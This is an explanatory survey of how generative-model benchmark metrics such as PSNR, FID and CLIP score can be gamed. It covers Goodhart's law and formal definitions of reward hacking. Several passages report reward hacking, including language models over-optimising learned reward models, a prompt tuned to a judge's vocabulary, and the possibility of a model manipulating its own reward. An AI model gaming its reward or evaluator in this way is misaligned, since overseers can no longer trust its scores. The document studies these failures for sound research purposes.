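# Metric gaming in generative-model benchmarks: how optimising one score can lower fidelity, and how evaluators guard against it

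## How generated images, 3D objects and text are scored

Generative models are computer programs that learn from examples to produce new images, videos, 3D objects or text. Researchers compare them by scoring their outputs, but a score can rise while the outputs get worse. In *LoGo*, Ma, Sharma and colleagues (2026) trained a video model to keep its scenes geometrically consistent as the camera moves. The consistency score rose from 16.9 to 19.2 decibels, but the frames lost sharpness and colour, and a score that predicts human preference fell from 5.09 to 4.47.

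The lost sharpness probably improved the consistency score. A program computes that score by rebuilding the scene in 3D from the video, projecting it back into each frame and measuring the mismatch. Ma and colleagues point out that smooth edges and greyish colours reduce the mismatch even if the scene is no more consistent.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with one or more scoring rules. Some rules are standard metrics, which many papers report. Others are custom scores made for one benchmark or property, such as the consistency score above.

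### Why there is no answer key

Millions of different pictures would be correct for the prompt "a dog on a beach", so a program that draws one cannot be scored against a list of correct answers, as a program that sorts photographs into cats and dogs can. As *MEt3R* (Asim, Wewer and colleagues, 2025) states, an individual generated sample has no ground truth, so metrics that measure the distance between an output and the true answer cannot be used.

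Many tasks require a model to preserve some content and invent the rest. For example, a video model that starts from a photograph and moves the camera to the right must keep what the photograph showed and invent what lay outside it. *CamPilot* (2026), a method for improving camera control, faced this problem when comparing generated video with real footage pixel by pixel. The invented regions could not match the footage, so *CamPilot* used estimated depth to identify the pixels already visible in the first view. The same problem arises when generating a 3D object from a single image. Researchers can scan a real shoe, give the generator one photograph of it and compare the result with the scan, but the photograph does not determine what the far side looks like.

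Fidelity can mean either how close one output is to its reference or how close a whole set of outputs is to real data. Evaluators also grade single outputs without a reference. *SRAM* (2025) proposes such a measure for 3D shapes and calls the quality it measures realism rather than fidelity.

### Comparing an output with a reference

Peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) starts from the mean squared error (MSE): subtract one image from the other pixel by pixel, square the differences and average them. It then divides the square of the largest possible pixel value, MAX, by that error and puts the result on a logarithmic scale, in decibels:

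$$\mathrm{PSNR} = 10\,\log_{10}\frac{\mathrm{MAX}^2}{\mathrm{MSE}}$$

A higher peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) is better. With pixel values from 0 to 255, an image in which every value is off by 10 has a mean squared error (MSE) of 100 and a PSNR of 28.1 dB. Halving the error to 5 adds about 6 dB.

PSNR depends only on the average squared error, so it does not reflect where the errors are or how they affect the picture. It also rewards blur, because a generator can score better by averaging the plausible values of each uncertain pixel than by picking one. Suppose a pixel next to an edge is equally likely to be black (0) or light grey (200). A generator that picks one of the two is right half the time and off by 200 otherwise, so its average squared error is 20,000. A generator that always picks 100 is never right, but its average squared error is only 10,000.

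The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares the brightness, contrast and structure of two images within small windows, using the means, variances and covariance of their pixels. Identical images score 1. SSIM matches human judgement somewhat better than PSNR but has related weaknesses. *M3-Score* (2026), which proposes a way to evaluate generated radiology images, cites medical cases in which both metrics failed to detect local structural errors and underestimated blurring.

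Learned perceptual image patch similarity (LPIPS) compares two images by their features instead of their pixels. It passes both images through an encoder, a pretrained network that turns an image or a text into a vector of features, and adds up the distances between their features at several layers. A lower score is better because it means the images are more similar. LPIPS agrees with human judgements of natural photographs more closely than PSNR or SSIM does, according to *M3-Score*, but it inherits the biases of ImageNet, the collection of labelled photographs used to train its encoder.

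All of these metrics score the image as a whole. In *Objectness Similarity*, Uchida, Togo and colleagues (2025) blurred the background in one copy of a rendered scene and the objects in another. People generally find the copy with sharp objects better, but the conventional metrics gave the better score to the copy with blurred objects.

For 3D shapes the usual measure is Chamfer distance. An evaluator scatters points over the surfaces of the generated shape P and the reference shape Q, finds for every point its nearest neighbour on the other shape, and averages the distances in both directions:

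$$\mathrm{CD}(P,Q)=\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p\in P}\min_{q\in Q}\lVert p-q\rVert+\frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q\in Q}\min_{p\in P}\lVert q-p\rVert$$

Some papers square the distances when computing Chamfer distance, so values from different papers may not be comparable. To illustrate the unsquared version, suppose P has points at 0 and 1 on a line, and Q has points at 0 and 3. The nearest-point distances from P to Q are 0 and 1, which average 0.5. From Q to P they are 0 and 2, which average 1. The Chamfer distance is the sum of these averages, 1.5. Both directions are needed because a generated chair can lack a leg while every point it does have lies close to the reference. In that case, only the average distance from the reference to the generated chair reflects the missing leg.

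Chamfer distance does not measure colour, texture or whether the points join up into a closed surface. It is also sensitive to outliers, so one stray fragment far from the body can worsen the score more than a surface that is rough all over. Evaluators often report it alongside image metrics because of these limits. *Cue3D* (2025), which compares seven single-image 3D generators, computes PSNR, SSIM and LPIPS on renders of each object and Chamfer distance on its geometry.

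Reference metrics for text work the same way. BLEU, from machine translation, and ROUGE, from summarisation, count the words and short word sequences that a generated text shares with a human-written one. A good paraphrase scores poorly on both, but a sentence can score well even if one added "not" reverses its meaning.

### Scoring one output with no reference

The CLIP score measures how well an image fits its prompt. CLIP is a pair of encoders, one for images and one for text, trained on 400 million captioned images to give matching images and captions similar vectors. The score is the cosine of the angle between the image's vector and the prompt's, with negative values set to zero, multiplied by 2.5. Developers of text-to-3D systems apply it to rendered views of the object, as the survey *3D Shape Generation* (2025) describes.

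The CLIP score was not designed to detect damage to an image, and CLIP's encoder seems poorly suited to this task. Uchida and colleagues tested a related measure, the CLIP similarity between two images, by blurring the objects in a scene one by one. The similarity sometimes rose or barely changed until four objects were blurred.

Learned preference models come closer to asking people. PickScore, for example, is a network trained on a large collection of human choices between two images made from the same prompt, and it predicts which image people would pick. HPSv3, the score that fell in the *LoGo* experiment, is another. Such a score combines prompt-following, visual quality and taste in a single number, so readers can't tell from the score alone which of them changed.

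A metric that scores one picture at a time also cannot measure variety. *Flow-GRPO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) trained an image generator to raise its PickScore. Without a limit on how far the model could drift from its starting point, different random seeds gave nearly identical pictures, even though image quality scores did not fall.

Evaluators can also have a vision-language model, a chatbot that accepts images, grade the output. *GeoFlow* (2026), a method for geometrically consistent video, does this with Google's Gemini and also tries the grade as a training signal. The model can grade nearly any property describable in a sentence, but its grades can shift with the wording, and errors too fine for it to detect don't lower the grade. Evaluators use language models to grade text in the same way, with the same limitations.

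### Scoring a whole set

The Fréchet inception distance (FID) gives one number to thousands of images together. An evaluator runs a set of real images and a set of generated ones through Inception-v3, an image classifier that serves here as the encoder, and keeps 2,048 features for each image. The comparison uses only the mean of the features, μ, and their covariance, Σ, which records how much each feature varies and which features vary together. With r for real and g for generated:

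$$\mathrm{FD}=\lVert\mu_r-\mu_g\rVert^2+\mathrm{Tr}\left(\Sigma_r+\Sigma_g-2(\Sigma_r\Sigma_g)^{1/2}\right)$$

Tr is the sum of the diagonal entries of a matrix. The first term measures how far apart the two averages are, the second how much the spreads differ. Lower is better. (The formula strictly gives the square of the distance, and papers report the square.)

With a single feature, the formula simplifies to (μ_r − μ_g)² + (σ_r − σ_g)², where μ is the mean and σ is the standard deviation. Suppose the feature is brightness, and real images have a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 2.

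- A generator with mean 6 and standard deviation 1 gets (5 − 6)² + (2 − 1)² = 2. The long form agrees: the variances are 4 and 1, and 4 + 1 − 2√(4 × 1) = 1, plus 1 for the means.
- A generator with the right mean, 5, but a standard deviation of only 0.5 gets 0 + 1.5² = 2.25. Its average is perfect and its images are too alike, and it does slightly worse.
- A generator that makes half its images with brightness exactly 3 and half with exactly 7 has mean 5 and standard deviation 2. Its distance is 0, although real brightness follows a bell curve and this generator never once produces the most common value.

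In *Rethinking FID*, Jayasumana, Ramalingam and colleagues tested the Fréchet distance on mixtures of Gaussians. They pulled the parts of a distribution further apart while holding its mean and covariance fixed, and the distance stayed at zero because it compares only those two statistics. The formula is exact only for normal distributions, and the Inception features of ordinary photographs failed every normality test they ran. They also found that a reliable estimate takes more than 20,000 images.

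Their comparison with human raters is stronger evidence against FID. They made a worse version of an image generator called Muse by stopping its refinement steps early. Raters saw pairs of images from the two versions for 1,633 prompts and preferred the full version in 92.5% of comparisons and the cut-down one in 6.9%. The cut-down version nevertheless had the better FID, 18.42 against 21.40 (lower is better). Nobody had tuned either version to lower its FID, so the metric can mislead even without optimisation.

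FID doesn't use the prompts, so a generator could score well with images that don't match them. Evaluators also can't use FID to identify which images are bad. The same formula works with other encoders, and its general name is Fréchet distance (FD). For 3D shapes, *3D Shape Generation* describes one version that uses point-cloud features and another that scores rendered images of the shapes. Some papers divide FD by the value for real validation images and call the ratio FDr.

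### Why benchmark makers invent custom scores

A generated video of a walk through a room might show a chair with three legs from one side and four from the other. Each frame may still look like a real photograph, so FID can be excellent, and PSNR can't be computed because there is no reference video. Asim and colleagues built MEt3R to measure this kind of inconsistency. A network called DUSt3R estimates a 3D position for every pixel in two frames, and an encoder computes features for both. MEt3R uses the 3D positions to project both sets of features into the first camera's view and takes their cosine similarity where they overlap. It repeats this with the frames swapped and subtracts the average of the two results from 1. The score lies between 0 and 2, with lower values for more consistent frames. Real video scores slightly above 0 because the 3D estimates are imperfect.

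MEt3R is designed to measure consistency between generated views independently of image quality. This independence makes the score informative, but it also means a generator can score well with poor images. Among the multi-view generators tested in the MEt3R paper, DFM was the most consistent but had the worst FID, and its renderings were blurry.

The CLIP score roughly measures how well an image matches its prompt, but checking a prompt for four giraffes requires counting them. The GenEval benchmark tests such prompts by running an object detector on the image and applying rules to the number, colour and position of the objects it finds. Liu and colleagues used GenEval as a training reward, along with a similar rule for legible writing. That rule divides the number of character edits needed to correct the text by the text's length and subtracts the result from one, with a minimum score of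 zero. A sign that should read OPEN but reads OPFN scores 0.75. Neither rule measures whether the image is pleasant to look at.

For robotics, the list of missing properties is longer. *3D Generation for Embodied AI and Robotic Simulation* (Ye, Mao and colleagues, 2026) explains that a cabinet in a simulator needs doors that turn on plausible joints, a mass, friction and a collision surface. A cabinet with none of these can look perfect in a rendered image.

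Some custom scores also track human opinion better than the standard ones. Uchida and colleagues compare features only within detected objects, and report a rank correlation with human ratings of 0.943 for 3D generators, against 0.314 for PSNR and 0.714 for FID. They tested only six generators, with 23 raters from their own laboratory. With six items, a correlation of 0.943 means the two rankings differ by one swap of adjacent items, so one more swap would change the figure noticeably.

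According to *3D Shape Generation*, comparisons between methods are less fair because some developers design their networks to do well on particular metrics, while others propose new metrics tailored to their own methods.

### What counts as metric gaming

Metric gaming means raising a score without improving what it is meant to measure, or while making it worse. It can be unintentional. *ABot-3DWorld 0* (2026), a generator of explorable 3D scenes, is trained with a reward for consistent motion. A nearly motionless video can satisfy that reward, so the developers added a second one to prevent this. *Towards Subject Consistency over Dynamic Subject Sets in Video Generation* (2026) reports that training on frame-to-frame consistency alone cut a score for the amount of motion from 92 to 85, because the model had learned to slow everything down. Metric gaming is usually called reward hacking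 when the model trains on the score as its reward, as in these examples. It is an instance of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop tracking its goal once it becomes a target.

An honest improvement can produce the same benchmark score as gaming. Liu and colleagues trained two versions of one image generator on GenEval, and both went from 0.63 to 0.95. A separate image quality score, DeQA, dropped from 4.07 to 2.77 in one version but was 4.01 in the other. Such a drop does not prove gaming, since a developer may knowingly accept it as a trade-off.

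Ma and colleagues also got most of their consistency gain without the washed-out frames. They blended in a reward for the video as a whole and alternated it with rewards for camera control and predicted preference. The final model reached 19.0 decibels, and its preference score rose above its starting point to 5.18. The preference score was one of the training rewards, so its rise is weaker evidence of improvement. VR-VQ, a quality score not used in training, rose from 0.21 to 0.37, but it had also risen to 0.32 in the version with the washed-out frames.

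Memorisation is a different fault. A generator that returned copies of its training photographs would have an excellent FID, and its images would be as good as the score implies, but it could not make new ones. *M3-Score* therefore measures memorisation and fidelity separately. Leaked test items are a related problem, which Liu and colleagues guarded against by removing training prompts that repeated a test prompt with the objects in a different order.

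In selective reporting, a researcher computes several scores, or runs several random seeds, and publishes only the favourable results. The model and its outputs don't change. If Ma and colleagues had published only the consistency score and VR-VQ, the version with the washed-out frames would have looked like an improvement, because it did better on both scores.

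## Why optimising one score can lower the others

Charles Goodhart, a British economist, wrote in a 1975 article on monetary policy that a statistical pattern "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". In 1997, the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave Goodhart's law the wording that most people now quote: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Donald Campbell, an American psychologist, had made a similar point by 1969.

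The law describes a tendency without explaining it. Under some explanations, a generator still improves, but by less than its score suggests, while under others it gets worse.

### Four ways a score and quality come apart

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four mechanisms, which Garrabrant had earlier proposed in a post called *Goodhart Taxonomy*.

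Regressional Goodhart comes from noise in the score. Someone who generates 1,000 images and keeps the one with the highest PickScore will probably get a good image, but its score will probably overstate how good it is.

In extremal Goodhart, optimisation moves outputs out of the range where score and quality rise together. Among ordinary photographs, for example, richer colours may go with higher ratings, but a generator trained to raise predicted ratings can produce colours richer than those in any photograph. *GARDO* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025), a paper on training image generators, lists extreme saturation and visual noise as typical results. *Embedded Agency* (2019) likens regressional Goodhart to interpolation and extremal Goodhart to extrapolation, and describes the extremal kind as harder to anticipate because behaviour changes sharply.

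Causal Goodhart arises when a feature correlates with quality but does not cause it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives the example of long answers. Informative answers tend to be long, so a scoring model may learn to reward length, and a text generator trained on that score will then write longer answers that are no better. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) reports a case that seems to fit. A revised prompt raised the share of explanations that an automated judge accepted from 23.1% to 80.0%, because the explanations used the judge's preferred vocabulary. The system's precision in identifying defects, which was its task, did not change.

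Adversarial Goodhart involves deliberate manipulation. A developer who wants to top a leaderboard could give every image a pattern too faint for people to see, which shifts the encoder's features and raises the score. The term also covers a model that manipulates its own reward. Gao and colleagues thought their 2022 models were too weak to do this.

### What selection does when the error is only noise

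Let Q be the quality of an output and E the metric's error, so that the score is S = Q + E. Suppose Q and E are independent and normally distributed with mean zero. For normal variables, the best estimate of Q from S is a straight line whose slope is the covariance of Q and S divided by the variance of S. Because Q and E are independent, that covariance is just the variance of Q. Writing 𝔼 for expected value:

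$$\mathbb{E}[Q\mid S]=S\cdot\frac{\mathrm{var}(Q)}{\mathrm{var}(Q)+\mathrm{var}(E)}$$

If both variances are 1, the expected quality is half the score, and the score has a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The highest of 1,000 draws from a standard normal distribution averages 3.24, so the highest-scoring of 1,000 candidates has an average score of about 4.6 and an average quality of about 2.3. Choosing by quality instead would raise that average quality to about 3.2.

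| Candidates | Average score of the winner | Average quality of the winner |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 |
| 10,000 | 5.4 | 2.7 |

The gap between score and quality widens as the number of candidates grows, but quality keeps rising. A noisier metric slows the rise without reversing it. If the error has a variance of 9 instead of 1, the top-scoring candidate out of 1,000 has a score of about 10 and an expected quality of 1.0. Such noise therefore cannot explain why the *LoGo* video model produced washed-out frames as its consistency score rose. Gao and colleagues similarly concluded that independent normal noise could not by itself explain why quality fell in their experiments.

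Noise makes it harder to rank the best candidates. In the example with equal variances, the correlation between score and quality is 0.71 over all candidates but about 0.25 among the top-scoring 0.1%. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, proved that this correlation goes to zero as selection gets stricter, though extremely slowly. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, extended the result to normal errors that are correlated with quality, provided quality varies more than the error does. They call the outcome benign because the expected quality of the selected outputs still grows without limit.

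The harm from a metric's errors depends on whether they favour the outputs that optimisation is likely to find. Wahi points out that a metric that overrates every output by the same amount still ranks them correctly, so selecting by it does no harm.

### How a score can rise while quality falls

Training changes a generator in small steps, usually along the gradient of the score, the direction in which the score rises fastest. A small step changes quality in proportion to the dot product of the score's gradient and quality's gradient, which is the sum of the products of their matching components. The step also improves quality if the dot product is positive, but lowers quality if it is negative.

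Consider a simplified video generator with two adjustable properties. Let a be the true consistency of the scene and b the amount of blur. True consistency raises both score and quality, with diminishing returns. Blur raises the score and lowers quality:

$$S=2a-a^2+b,\qquad Q=2a-a^2-b$$

$$\nabla S=(2-2a,\;1),\qquad \nabla Q=(2-2a,\;-1),\qquad \nabla S\cdot\nabla Q=(2-2a)^2-1$$

At the start, a and b are both 0 and the dot product is 3, so the first steps improve score and quality together. Consistency then becomes harder to improve. When a reaches 0.5, the dot product is zero and quality peaks at 0.40, with the score at 1.1. Beyond that point, most of the increase in the score comes from blur. Quality falls back to its starting value of 0 when the score is about 2, and to −1 when the score is 3.

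The training rule was the same throughout, and each step raised the score. A developer who checked quality only early in training would have seen quality improve.

In *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*, Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026) observed a similar pattern when they trained an image generator on its CLIP score alone. After 200 steps, the CLIP score was up 3.4% and two scores that predict human preference were down by less than 0.1%. After 400 steps, the CLIP score was up 7.3%, but the preference scores were down 2.8% and 4.4%.

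Quality can also fall because of changes that the score does not measure. Suppose a third property, c, represents a colour cast that lowers quality by c² but does not affect the score. The gradient of the score has no component along c, so training on the score neither pushes the colours away from their starting point nor pulls them back. This is called a blind direction because people notice the change but the metric does not penalise it.

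A generator already trained on real photographs starts with c close to 0, because that training penalised unrealistic colours. Further training on the score alone removes this penalty. The same network weights affect consistency, blur and colour, so an update that improves consistency can also shift the colours slightly. Since 0 is the best value for c, a shift away from it in either direction lowers quality. If these shifts are random and each has a typical size s, the average value of c² after n steps is ns², so the expected loss of quality grows in proportion to the number of steps.

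In practice, variety was a blind direction of this kind when Liu and colleagues trained on PickScore.

In other cases, aspects of the output compete for a limited resource, such as network capacity or picture area. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) describes a result by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell about a score that covers only some of the features that matter. Optimising such a score can make the true value arbitrarily low if each feature has diminishing returns and increasing it requires giving up more and more of the others.

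Finally, a learned score may be inaccurate for unfamiliar outputs. He and colleagues note that a preference model trained on a finite collection of images is accurate only for images like those in the collection. Training against the score can produce images unlike those, which the model may score too highly. The two-property example above does not include this effect, since blur raised the score at the same rate throughout. The example could include it by letting the gradient of the score change direction once the outputs became unfamiliar.

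### Errors with heavy tails

A distribution has a heavy tail if the probability of extreme values shrinks more slowly than any exponential. When a score is the sum of quality and a heavy-tailed error, a very high score is usually due to a very large error, so it is little evidence of quality.

Theorists have worked out what happens to expected quality for several combinations of quality and error, as selection by score gets stricter.

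| Quality | Error | Expected quality of the selected outputs | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal, varying less than quality | Keeps rising | Majka and El-Mhamdi |
| Spread evenly from 0 to 1 | Exponential, independent | Rises, then levels off | El-Mhamdi and Hoang |
| Spread evenly from 0 to 1 | Power law, independent | Rises, then falls back to the unselected average | El-Mhamdi and Hoang |
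| Exponential | Heavy-tailed, larger for poor outputs | Goes to its minimum | Majka and El-Mhamdi |
| No lower limit | Heavier-tailed for poor outputs | Falls without limit | El-Mhamdi and Hoang |

The exponential case levels off once the threshold is so high that every output needs a positive error to pass it. Raising the threshold further then cuts the chances of good and poor outputs by the same factor, so the advantage of good outputs stays the same.

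If the errors in a score follow a power law, selecting outputs with very high scores is almost random with respect to quality. For example, if the chance of an error larger than x falls as x to the power −2.5, an output of quality 1 is 5.7 times as likely as one of quality 0 to score above 2, but only 1.3 times as likely to score above 10 and 1.03 times as likely to score above 100.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang derive a rough limit on how selective one can safely be when a score has such errors. If score and quality have a correlation of 0.99, keeping less than the top 14% may be counterproductive. Keeping only the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995.

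If a metric's errors are independent of quality, selecting outputs that score above a threshold cannot lower average quality, whatever the errors' distribution, because a better output is always at least as likely to pass as a worse one. Selection can do worse than chance only if the errors depend on quality, as in the last two rows of the table. In the last row, the error has a mean of zero and the same variance at every level of quality, so an evaluator who checked only the mean and variance would find nothing wrong with the metric.

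*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) examines whether developers can prevent the damage by keeping a trained model close to the original. The usual measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two models produce every output with the same probability and grows as the probabilities differ. The paper proves that keeping the divergence small is not enough if the score's error has a heavy tail. A model can then behave normally almost all the time but very occasionally produce an output with an extremely high score. This can make its average score arbitrarily high while its divergence stays close to zero and its outputs are no more useful than before. If the error has a light tail and is independent of quality, loosening the limit on divergence can raise quality indefinitely.

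Kwa and colleagues also examined two reward models, which are networks trained to score text as people would. The scores of 16,000 replies written by a language model looked roughly normally distributed. Scores for 30,000 random strings were harder to interpret but consistent with a light tail. This suggests that the errors have light tails too, although they could only measure the distribution of the whole score.

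Many image scores have a fixed maximum. SSIM and GenEval cannot exceed 1, and the CLIP score cannot exceed 2.5. Such scores cannot strictly have a heavy tail, though they can behave as if they did over the values they actually take. If optimising one of them lowers quality, blind directions and unfamiliar outputs seem more likely causes than a heavy tail.

### Over-optimisation curves

In 2022, Gao and colleagues systematically measured the rise and fall of quality, using language models of the GPT-3 generation. Collecting enough human ratings would have been too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They had this "gold" model label the preferred answer in each of 100,000 pairs. They then trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on those labels and optimised a text generator against each one.

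In best-of-n sampling, the generator writes n answers and the program keeps the one with the highest score from the small model. In reinforcement learning, training changes the generator to raise that score. With both methods, the gold score first rose and then fell, while the small model's score kept rising.

Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score, R, against d, the square root of the KL divergence from the original generator. For best-of-n this divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n, or about 5.9 for n = 1,000. Two formulas fitted the curves, with α and β estimated separately for each method:

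$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}=d(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}=d(\alpha-\beta\ln d)$$

For best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β). Gao and colleagues chose the formula using n up to 1,000, then confirmed its predictions up to 60,000. Larger reward models had a smaller β, so the eventual loss was smaller. Noise alone would give a nearly straight line in d with a lower slope than the small model's score, and they interpret α as this slope. They attribute the β term, which bends the curve down, mostly to extremal Goodhart.

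A text generator with 6 billion parameters reached its peak gold score at almost the same divergence as one with 1.2 billion, so using a larger generator did not allow more optimisation before the gold score fell. Adding a penalty on divergence had the same effect as stopping the training early and did not improve the gold score available at a given divergence, though Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their training settings. The gold model was itself only a substitute for people, and the particular formulas may not hold for image generators.

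*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* reports that, across a wide range of simulated environments, quality often fell once optimisation passed a critical point. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, proved that expected quality under best-of-n changes direction at most once as n grows, whether it first rises or falls.

Whether picking the highest-scoring output raises or lowers quality depends on how quality varies with the score. Suppose an image's quality equals its score percentile, as a fraction, up to the 90th percentile, and is zero above that because the metric overrates worthless images. The correlation between percentile and quality is still 0.50. A single random image has an average quality of 0.41. The highest-scoring of three images averages 0.49, but the highest-scoring of ten averages only 0.29, and the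 highest-scoring of fifty is almost always worthless.

Khalaf and colleagues call the turning point the hacking threshold. Their algorithm, HedgeTune, locates it from a set of outputs that have both a proxy score and a true score, so a developer must be able to measure true quality for at least some outputs.

### Formal definitions of reward hacking

Reinforcement learning has formal definitions of reward hacking. They use the word "policy" for a rule that chooses actions, which for a generator means the trained model and the way it samples. J₁(π) and J₂(π) are the average total rewards of policy π under two reward functions. According to Skalse and colleagues, the two functions are hackable, relative to a given set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ such that

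$$J_1(\pi)<J_1(\pi')\quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi)>J_2(\pi')$$

That is, the two functions rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. FID and human raters ranked the two versions of the Muse image generator in opposite orders, too. This case is only an analogy, because FID is not an average over individual images.

A cleaning robot illustrates how much a reward can leave out before it misranks plans. Suppose the true reward is 1 for each of three rooms cleaned. A proxy that counts only the attic and the bedroom scores some unequal plans as equal, but it never ranks a worse plan above a better one. A proxy that counts only the attic ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning both other rooms, even though the true reward for cleaning both is higher.

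Skalse and colleagues proved that if policies may choose at random with any probabilities, two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same value. For any finite set of policies that differ in behaviour, however, there are always unhackable pairs that meet neither condition. A score can therefore be safe for comparing a fixed list of generators but become hackable when someone trains a new one. Hackability shows only that a reversal is possible, and a training run may never reach it.

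Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, proposed a narrower definition that measures the result against a reference policy, π_ref, such as the model before optimisation. The proxy must have a positive correlation, r, with the true reward on the behaviour of the reference policy. This excludes scores that were never reasonable to begin with. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy does worse than the reference on the true reward, R:

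$$J(\pi,R)<J(\pi_{\text{ref}},R)$$

In one test, a program controls some of the cars in a traffic simulator. Average speed is a reasonable proxy for short journeys when people drive normally. But when the program optimised average speed, its cars blocked the motorway's on-ramps, so traffic already on the motorway moved fast while other drivers waited indefinitely. The true reward fell from about −2,300 to −57,400.

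Laidlaw and colleagues also proved a lower bound on the true improvement. Let G be the gain in the proxy and T the gain in the true reward, each measured in standard deviations under the reference policy. Let χ² be the chi-squared divergence, another measure of how far the policy's behaviour has moved from the reference. Then

$$T\ge\frac{1}{r}\left(G-\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

For example, if the proxy rises by 2 standard deviations with a divergence of 9 and a correlation of 0.9, the true reward must have risen by at least 0.77 standard deviations. If the correlation is only 0.5, the bound drops to −1.2, so the true reward may have fallen.

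Which cases count as reward hacking depends on the definition. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) calls the definition by Skalse and colleagues particularly strict, and applies it to a set of just two policies, the optimised one and the reference. In the blur example above, quality falls once the score passes 1.1, but under the reference-policy definition hacking begins only when the score passes about 2 and quality drops below its starting value. The prompt that imitated a judge's vocabulary would not count either, because the system's precision stayed the same. The early fall in quality and the imitative prompt are both still metric gaming in the broader sense.

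Work by He and colleagues applies the reference-policy definition to image generators, but the definition still requires a measure of true quality. In their experiments on language models, Laidlaw and colleagues used a large reward model as the true reward and a smaller one as the proxy. They did not train directly on the larger reward model for comparison, because they had found that a language model could hack it too, given enough optimisation.

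## Image generators trained directly on the Fréchet distance

Researchers have mostly used FID to compare finished image generators. Training on it is harder, because a reliable FID estimate requires tens of thousands of images and a training step usually handles about a thousand at most. Several groups have now found ways to train on FID despite this limit.

### Early attempts

Mathiasen and Hvilshøj (2020), in *Backpropagating through Fréchet Inception Distance*, found a fast way to compute the gradient of FID, which shows how to change each generated image to lower the score. The slow step is taking the square root of a 2,048 × 2,048 matrix. They computed the number they needed from a much smaller matrix, with one row per image in the batch. For a batch of 128 images, this cut the time from about 12 seconds to 0.23 seconds.

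They then added FID to the training loss of three generative adversarial networks (GANs). In a GAN, a second network called the discriminator learns to tell generated images from real ones, and the generator learns to fool it. FID fell in all three. In SNGAN, which generates small images, it fell from 21.8 to 11.5.

To test whether the pictures also improved, Mathiasen and Hvilshøj took BigGAN, a trained GAN, and continued training it on FID without its discriminator. A bird with no beak gained something like a beak, and a headless dog gained ears, eyes or a head, but some dogs ended up with two heads. This may be because FID compares averages over the whole set. If one feature counted heads and the generated dogs had too few on average, adding a second head to one dog would correct the average just as much as adding a first head to another.

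SNGAN began to produce unrealistic artefacts when Mathiasen and Hvilshøj removed its discriminator early in training. Glow, a different kind of generator that has no discriminator, also produced unrealistic artefacts. They suspected that SNGAN's discriminator had been penalising flaws that FID did not. They also asked researchers to label any generator trained on FID, to keep comparisons fair.

### Lowering FID without changing an image

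In *The Role of ImageNet Classes in Fréchet Inception Distance*, Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues (2022) lowered FID without changing the generator. They made 250,000 images with StyleGAN2, a GAN trained on photographs of faces, and gave each image a weight. They adjusted the weights to minimise the FID of the weighted set, then drew 50,000 images at random, favouring those with higher weights.

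FID fell from 5.30 to 1.78. An improvement that large should be obvious to the eye, but random samples showed no clear difference. Images with visible artefacts were about as common among the most heavily weighted tenth as among the least. The Fréchet distance also fell much less with encoders that had not learned to classify ImageNet photographs:

| Encoder | What it learned from | Fall in Fréchet distance |
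|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | ImageNet categories | 66.4% |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet categories | 37.0% |
| SwAV | Images without labels | 12.7% |
| CLIP | Images with captions | 4.3% |

Inception-v3 was trained on ImageNet, which has no category for people or faces. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues mapped which parts of a face picture affect FID most, and often found areas outside the face where Inception-v3 had detected a seat belt or a bow tie. A set of faces can therefore get a better FID by containing the right proportion of pictures in which Inception-v3 detects a seat belt. Matching only how often each category was the top prediction lowered FID by 11%.

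The images may have improved slightly. The distance based on CLIP fell by about 11% for pictures of cats and of places, which is stronger evidence of improvement than the 4.3% fall for faces.

The same weakness can mislead evaluators even when nobody is trying to lower FID. Projected FastGAN, whose discriminator contains a network trained on ImageNet, can match StyleGAN2's FID on faces while producing more distorted faces. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues still consider FID reliable for tracking a single training run, but not for comparing very different designs. They advise confirming any gain with an encoder that was not trained on ImageNet.

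### Blind directions of an encoder

A colour image of 256 by 256 pixels consists of 196,608 numbers, which Inception-v3 reduces to 2,048 features. For small changes, the features depend on at most 2,048 independent combinations of pixel values, which leaves at least 194,560 independent ways to alter the image slightly with almost no effect on the features. Many of these alterations are also invisible to people, but training on the features does nothing to prevent the visible ones.

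The Fréchet formula also ignores some differences in the features that Inception-v3 extracts. Those features may well reflect the extra head on the two-headed dogs, but the formula does not penalise it.

### How FD-loss works

*Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation* (Yang, Geng and colleagues, April 2026) introduced FD-loss, which further trains a finished generator using only a Fréchet distance as the loss. It needs no discriminator, and the only real-image data it uses are stored feature means and covariances.

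A batch of 1,024 images is too small to estimate the covariance of 2,048 features, and computing gradients through 50,000 images at every step would be too expensive. FD-loss therefore estimates the statistics from many recent images but computes gradients only for the newest batch. Each step goes as follows:

1. The generator makes 1,024 images, and a fixed encoder computes their features, φ(x).
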